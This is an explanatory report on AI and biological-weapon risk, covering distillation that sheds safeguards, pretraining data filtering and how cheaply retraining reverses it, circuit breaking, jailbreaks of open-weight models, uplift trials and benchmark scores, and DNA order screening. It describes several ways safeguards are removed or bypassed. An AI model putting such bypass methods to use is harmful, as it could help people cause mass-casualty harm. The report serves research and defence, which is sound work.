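Anthropic says it disrupted such campaigns by seven laboratories based in China between February and September 2026. It attributes the largest to people affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It targeted capabilities including software engineering and long tasks that a model carries out with tools.

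Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model trained on its answers. The filters and account checks are separate from the answers, so the new model cannot learn them. It could learn to refuse from examples of Claude refusing, but a developer who wants Claude's abilities has little reason to keep those examples.

Anthropic also reports that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology. This is probably because the student model already learned biology in pre-training, and better reasoning helps it use more of that knowledge. Blocking every dangerous answer from the teacher model would therefore not make the student safe.

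Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and its evidence about distilled models comes from its own research. But the point about safeguards does not depend on who did the copying or why. It would also apply to a model distilled with permission, unless its developer built new safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

A defence for open-weight models has to be built into the weights. The main one is to remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Several large developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

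O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program first searched every training document for technical terms associated with biological threats. About 92% contained too few to need a closer look. A classifier could then check the rest and separate the dangerous documents from ordinary biology. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

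In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged. In another version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training and kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, which experts had written to be harmless in themselves. But a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

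The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored lower than an unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice test, but the best post-training methods lowered scores further. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering helped most when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than 10 times as much as models with post-training safeguards. Training on unrelated text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

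These models are small and weak by current standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion the researchers used to train each model.

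They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless set of questions and documents used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous set might require scarcer expertise. These obstacles would deter an amateur more than a state laboratory that already has experts and records.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. The training had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

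### Removing words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from training data wastes harmless text. An article about farming might mention an infection in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve the rest of biology.

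To measure the effect, they compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted medical text. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing *C* makes prediction errors of size *L*. The researchers estimated *C₀(L)*, the amount of computing at which an unfiltered model would do equally badly. The slowdown is

C / C₀(L)

In the largest model studied, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model would have reached the same level with less than one seven-thousandth of the training. Removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable open-weight models are far larger than any in the study.

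The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Their written answers were sometimes repetitive or confidently false, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. This was the intended result, but it shows why filtering is a poor safeguard against many harmful medical requests. A developer could remove a narrow area of weapons research from a medical model's training data, but removing everything that could be used to injure a patient would also remove the knowledge needed for treatment.

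A model without medical knowledge should also be able to refuse medical questions, since an invented answer can be dangerous. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens then refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse notably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

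Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour in general. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to jailbreak. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness or willingness to comply, which require no special knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, alternating ordinary training on filtered text with adjustments that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model of 1 billion weights trained this way then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach an unfiltered model's level as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression can also make a model worse at predicting the text its developers want it to learn, although this trade-off improved as the models grew.

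### When someone supplies the missing material

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact appears in the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract containing the answer. A chatbot connected to a search engine could find such material itself.

Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented many of these answers. Combining it with filtering protected models better than either method alone. But every combination the researchers tried failed when they both retrained a model and supplied the missing text.

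The researchers point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about a single fact in an abstract, but it is less reassuring for a long technical document that a novice could not follow without help, because explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without dangerous material, then connect it to a restricted library only for users with trusted access. Someone who jailbroke the public version would then have less dangerous material to extract.

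### Models of proteins and genomes

Biologists train some of the models most relevant to their field on protein or genetic sequences, instead of the ordinary text used for chatbots. They use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. Their most common safeguard has been to filter the training data, and they excluded large amounts of data on viruses when training two prominent models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

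Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced the models' abilities with viruses, and larger models lost more. The unfiltered models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved considerably from the smallest model to the largest. The filtered models improved only about 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection against many others.

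Retraining the largest model on the missing data cost less than $80 in computing and almost entirely restored its performance. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Suitable data is easier to get for protein models, because most of it is public.

Findings differ on whether lost abilities are harder to restore in larger models. In their protein study, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of the original training to recover the lost ability, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The answer matters for the largest open-weight models because most people would be stopped by a safeguard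 that cost millions of dollars to remove, but not by one that cost $80.

Filtering may also remove less knowledge than it appears to. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, even without retraining, Evo 2's internal activity contained usable information about properties the filtering was meant to hide.

None of these studies measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues scored how well their models predicted protein properties, and there is no accepted way to convert those scores into a level of danger. They withheld their models, retraining code and filtered data because their work could be misused. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling data looks promising, because training their models on some virus families did not make them good at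 predicting the proteins of another.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so it has to consider how people could modify the model as well as how it behaves at release. Testing only whether the original model refuses harmful requests would miss what modified versions could do.

OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then measured how dangerous it had become. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not pose a "substantially" greater danger than existing models and released it. Hundreds of altered versions have since appeared.

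This kind of test assumes that the refusals will fail, and OpenAI's conclusion was about how much the models could add to what was already available. NBC News' later jailbreak of gpt-oss therefore does not contradict that conclusion.

Transformer objects that OpenAI compared its model with a shifting baseline of existing models, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The baseline is a particular problem because each release raises it for the next. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last, a developer could reasonably call every increase insubstantial, yet the tenth model after the first would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the first. A fixed limit would prevent this drift, but developers would have to agree on what to measure.

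A careful developer also cannot make its rivals run the same tests. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, though they may have tested the models privately.

Government testers can fill some of this gap when a company offers a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable in early cyber tests than the latest leading models. The assessment did not focus on biology, and 11 days would be a short time for biology tests. SecureBio needed 18 days for its pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, even with OpenAI's cooperation.

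### Whether to publish the weights

NTIA, an agency in the US Department of Commerce, argued in a 2024 report that open weights reduce the control of a few large companies over the market and let groups with few resources take part in research. Open weights also let people use a model without sending their data to anyone else, which suits hospitals with privacy rules. Small laboratories that cannot get trusted access can use open-weight models too.

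Openness also helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how removing training data changes a model, which outsiders cannot do through a chat window. If only the developers of closed models could run such experiments, no one else could check their conclusions.

The case for restricting open weights is strongest for severe harms, because a released model can reach everyone and can't be recalled, since copies and altered versions spread easily. NTIA warned that open weights could make it easier for people without expertise to design, produce or use chemical and biological weapons. Such people might be unable to build a capable model or jailbreak a closed one, but with open weights they wouldn't need to do either.

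Supporters of open release can argue that withholding one model achieves little when another developer will soon publish something similar. This argument is good when an equivalent model is already available, but poor when the model would be the first to provide a dangerous ability. Even a delay of several months could help if health agencies and DNA suppliers used it to prepare.

Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where developers and institutions can manage the risks, along with investment in the ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. A developer could publish a general model trained without weapons-related biology and keep a more capable version for approved researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method suited to this, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small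 part of the model that the developer can remove before release.

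## How much a chatbot's answer helps someone cause harm

How much a forbidden answer helps someone cause harm depends on whether it is accurate, whether it adds to what a search would find, and whether the person could act on it. An accurate answer may still not help, because it repeats a textbook or because only an expert could follow it.

### The virology test

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests of knowledge. In April 2025 a team drawn mainly from two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, released the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, aiming for ones that a web search could not answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and human experts averaged 22.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

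The best-known result is that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists when compared with each on questions in that expert's own specialty. This does not mean that o3 answered 94% of the questions correctly. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The result therefore reflects search as well as accuracy, because the model beat specialists who had the internet.

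The scoring exaggerates the gap. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who judges each statement correctly 87% of the time scores about 43%, nearly double, despite a fairly small advantage on each statement. Strict marking is still reasonable for laboratory work, where one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

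In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that the best score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Scores have risen further since. The later figures below come from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), its September system card, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam, released in November, is Reflection AI's first open-weight model.

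| Model | Version of the test | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original, with images | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With images | 48.3% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | With images, updated software | 58% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Text only, July 2026 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Beam (open-weight) | Text only, July 2026 | 52% | 21.1% |

The text-only scores are not strictly comparable with the others, but they show that expert-level answers are now available from models that anyone can download. Reflection AI also ran a SecureBio test on laboratory work with human pathogens. All 13 open-weight models scored at least 48.3%, and a score of 31% was enough to beat the typical expert.

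None of this shows what a beginner could do with the answers. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and its questions include a technical description of the problem that a beginner would have to work out alone.

### How researchers measure uplift

In an uplift trial, the people working without a model usually have the internet, so the result shows what the model adds to a search. Researchers often report it as a ratio:

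uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of 2 means little without the underlying rates, because success could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. And if half the comparison group succeeds, the ratio can't exceed 2, however much the model helps.

Early trials were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams used either the web alone or the web and a language model. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the two groups about 64% of the time. Two laboratory pilots in 2025 had eight and ten participants. One found no evidence that the model helped, and the other found a trend in favour of the model but was too small to confirm it.

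Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial on computer-based biology problems, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with or without models, and some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

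People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had the internet but no model on three of the four tests with expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This is good evidence that models add a lot to a search when the task is to answer a hard question, though nobody had to carry out an experiment. But the written results depend on only ten people, who knew when they were in the comparison condition. Most of those who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but may also have given them little reason to persist without a model.

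### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

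The participants worked on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedure, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the classifiers cannot explain the results.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

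The uncertainty is wide because the work was harder than expected and produced few successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The group using models did better on less demanding measures. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in the laboratory), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also finished about six days sooner. In the later tasks, it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

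Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that using a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For beginners using models from mid-2025, a very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a meaningful one is still possible.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample, which further limits the risk of bias.

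### Why the two kinds of test disagree

This is partly because experts write the questions in knowledge tests. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not recognise what went wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, or notice when the answer is mistaken. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

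People also fail to use models as well as they could. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, so more time with a chatbot might not have helped.

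Another factor is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university-level biology may benefit more from chatbots than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the replies. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the models' effect, but they could check this only for cell culture, and all their participants were close to beginners.

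The trial is also more than a year old, and models have improved considerably since. Repeating it with current models could produce a different result, particularly in analysing DNA sequences, where the earlier models failed.

### Trials with newer models

AI companies run their own trials, which mostly test planning. In one trial from Anthropic's February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others used Claude models whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4.

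Plans written with Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times over the comparison score of 25%. Anthropic had decided that a model needed stronger protections at an uplift of 2.8, which would have taken an average of 70%. That is within the reported margin of 13 points either way, and the company applied the stronger protections even though Opus 4 scored below the threshold. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% does not mean a plan was 63% of the way to working.

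Anthropic did not repeat this trial for Claude Opus 4.6. It reserves such expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for lighter protections, and assumes that the strongest models need the full set. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves the least direct evidence about the models that could most help someone cause harm.

In another trial, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level expertise to work out how to reconstruct a virus. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that they averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, which was released to selected users in April 2026, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In February, Anthropic had treated an average of 1.8 or more failures as enough to rule out a more serious level of danger. The newer model's average was still well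 above that threshold, but closer to it than Opus 4.6's.

Anthropic asked specialists to rate the help given by Mythos 5.1, released in September, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

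The reviewers found numerical errors of a factor of ten or more, as well as figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into later steps, so an early mistake could undermine months of a beginner's work.

A separate exercise suggests how much models can help people who already have some training. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but the exercise had no comparison group to test this.

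To test Beam, Reflection AI gave twenty people with no scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. None of them entered a laboratory. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

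The company concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this because it had no group working without a model, and it is too small to rule out rare successes. If one novice in ten could produce a high-scoring plan, a group of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. The median is also a poor measure of the danger, because a developer should worry most about the exceptional person, and one novice did get a substantial score in an afternoon.

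MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review, recommends that Anthropic scale up its trials with human participants and arrange independent risk assessments.

### How developers rate the danger

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that, with safeguards in place, its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". The company was much less certain about the models' underlying abilities, and said that Opus 4 and its successors might be able to significantly help someone with a basic technical education.

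Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months and dozens of questions to make a biological weapon, and would therefore need a jailbreak that kept working without making the answers worse. The company knew of no such jailbreak circulating publicly since it introduced improved filters in May 2025. It had learned of others privately, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

Anthropic admits that it may be wrong that a jailbreak would have to work for months. If someone could get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone, a jailbreak that worked for one afternoon might be enough. It also gives three reasons why it is hard to judge real danger from test scores: it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

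By September Anthropic had dropped the "very" and was calling the same risk "low, but still not negligible". The system card refers readers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. That report disclosed a lapse in the safeguards Anthropic had relied on for its February judgement. Over eleven months, the company had run millions of chats with contractors without its biological filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

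Inventing a new weapon is a separate category because it would take rare expertise. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic had been less confident about the earlier Mythos 5, calling its conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

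Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Anthropic's threshold instead concerns how much a model could help someone, whatever else is available. A model could therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold and still receive a "Limited" rating if equally capable models were already public.

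Beam scored slightly higher on the text-only version of the virology test than Opus 4.6 did on the version with images. Anthropic uses filters with Opus 4.6, but anyone can download Beam and run it without any.

### The dispute over the published transcripts

People who read the transcripts that scientists shared with The New York Times in April 2026 disagreed about them, partly because they had different users in mind.

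Biosecurity experts who found the answers dangerous were concerned about more than the facts in them. David Relman, who tested an unreleased model, said it answered questions he had not thought to ask. Search engines rarely do that, and it could matter greatly to someone who does not know what a plan is missing. Another scientist received 8,000 words of instructions from a Google tool and judged that they could significantly help a malicious person despite their errors, which matter less if the reader can correct them.

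These experts also argue that even a small increase in the number of people able to attempt a biological attack would be serious, because a successful one could kill millions. There have been only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, most of them fairly small, and most experts told The New York Times that a catastrophe remains unlikely. Kevin Esvelt illustrated the concern in 2023 by using ChatGPT's advice to gather the unassembled components of a pathogen, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. This showed that the advice was accurate, although Esvelt is an expert and stopped before the most difficult work.

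The companies replied that accurate text does not by itself give someone the ability to act. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to carry out an attack. OpenAI said the example it was shown would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, and Google said its chatbot's answers contained only public information.

The trials give the companies some support. Beginners in the laboratory gained little, and every plan in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial had critical failures. But plans in that trial were much better with Anthropic's model than with the internet alone, which is hard to reconcile with the view that public information makes the answers harmless. Trials with novices also don't test whether the transcripts could help skilled biologists, as the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn worried.

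The most direct evidence supports sceptics who stress hands-on skill. Almost nobody in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, even with eight weeks, proper equipment and no need to hide. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. But he was also concerned about experienced people using AI, because they already have the manual skill and may lack only some knowledge outside their specialty.

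The argument from skill applies less to simpler crimes, such as poisoning a relative or causing the kind of eye injury ChatGPT described in the 2024 test. None of these trials measured how much a chatbot helps with such small-scale harm, so their reassuring results may not hold for it.

A blind comparison could narrow the dispute. Researchers could ask a competent person to spend several hours searching for the same information, then give independent experts the search results and the chatbot's answers without saying which was which. The experts would still disagree about how skilled an attacker might be, but they could establish whether the chatbot's answers added anything to the search results. The New York Times reported no such comparison. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that it disclosed.

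### The arrest of a physician in India

In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group. They said he had been trying to make a lethal toxin. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and Google searches that used AI.

This is evidence that a suspected attacker consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot helped him. The newspaper did not report what he asked, what ChatGPT replied, whether he used a jailbreak or whether he followed any of the advice. OpenAI said that, judging from public reports, he had looked for information already available online. Google said it did not have enough information to comment. The charges are police accusations, and the newspaper did not mention a verdict.

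A doctor can find and understand technical material without a chatbot more easily than most people can. To measure how much the chatbot helped him, investigators would have to compare the transcripts with his other searches and notes, and establish which of them changed what he did.

### Barriers that remain after an answer

Someone with accurate instructions still has to obtain materials and equipment, do the work successfully and avoid attention, often for months. The laboratory trial supplied the room, equipment and materials, which a person working in secret would have to get without that help.

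An attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. The overall chance is one in 1,000. If a chatbot raises the chance of a workable plan to 50%, the overall chance rises to one in 400. Halving the chance of getting the materials would then reduce it to one in 800.

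The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a barrier unrelated to chatbots can offset much of the help chatbots give. They also leave out how many people try to cause harm. Uplift trials cannot measure whether chatbots encourage more attempts, because the researchers tell every participant to attempt the task.

Screening of DNA orders is the most important of these barriers to biological weapons. Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous pathogens. The check works the same way whether the customer got the instructions from a chatbot or somewhere else.

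Screening also has weaknesses. A 2025 study in *Science* found that AI tools could design sequences that screening software failed to recognise as dangerous. The researchers proposed a way to improve the software, according to The New York Times.

Developers now test whether their chatbots could help someone defeat the screening. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not do this reliably. The company plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the resulting DNA would work.

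Even perfect screening software would work only at the companies that use it. Many suppliers screen, but not all do, so a buyer refused by one can look for another that does not check. This is the main argument for the proposal before Congress to make screening compulsory, although a US law would not bind suppliers in other countries.
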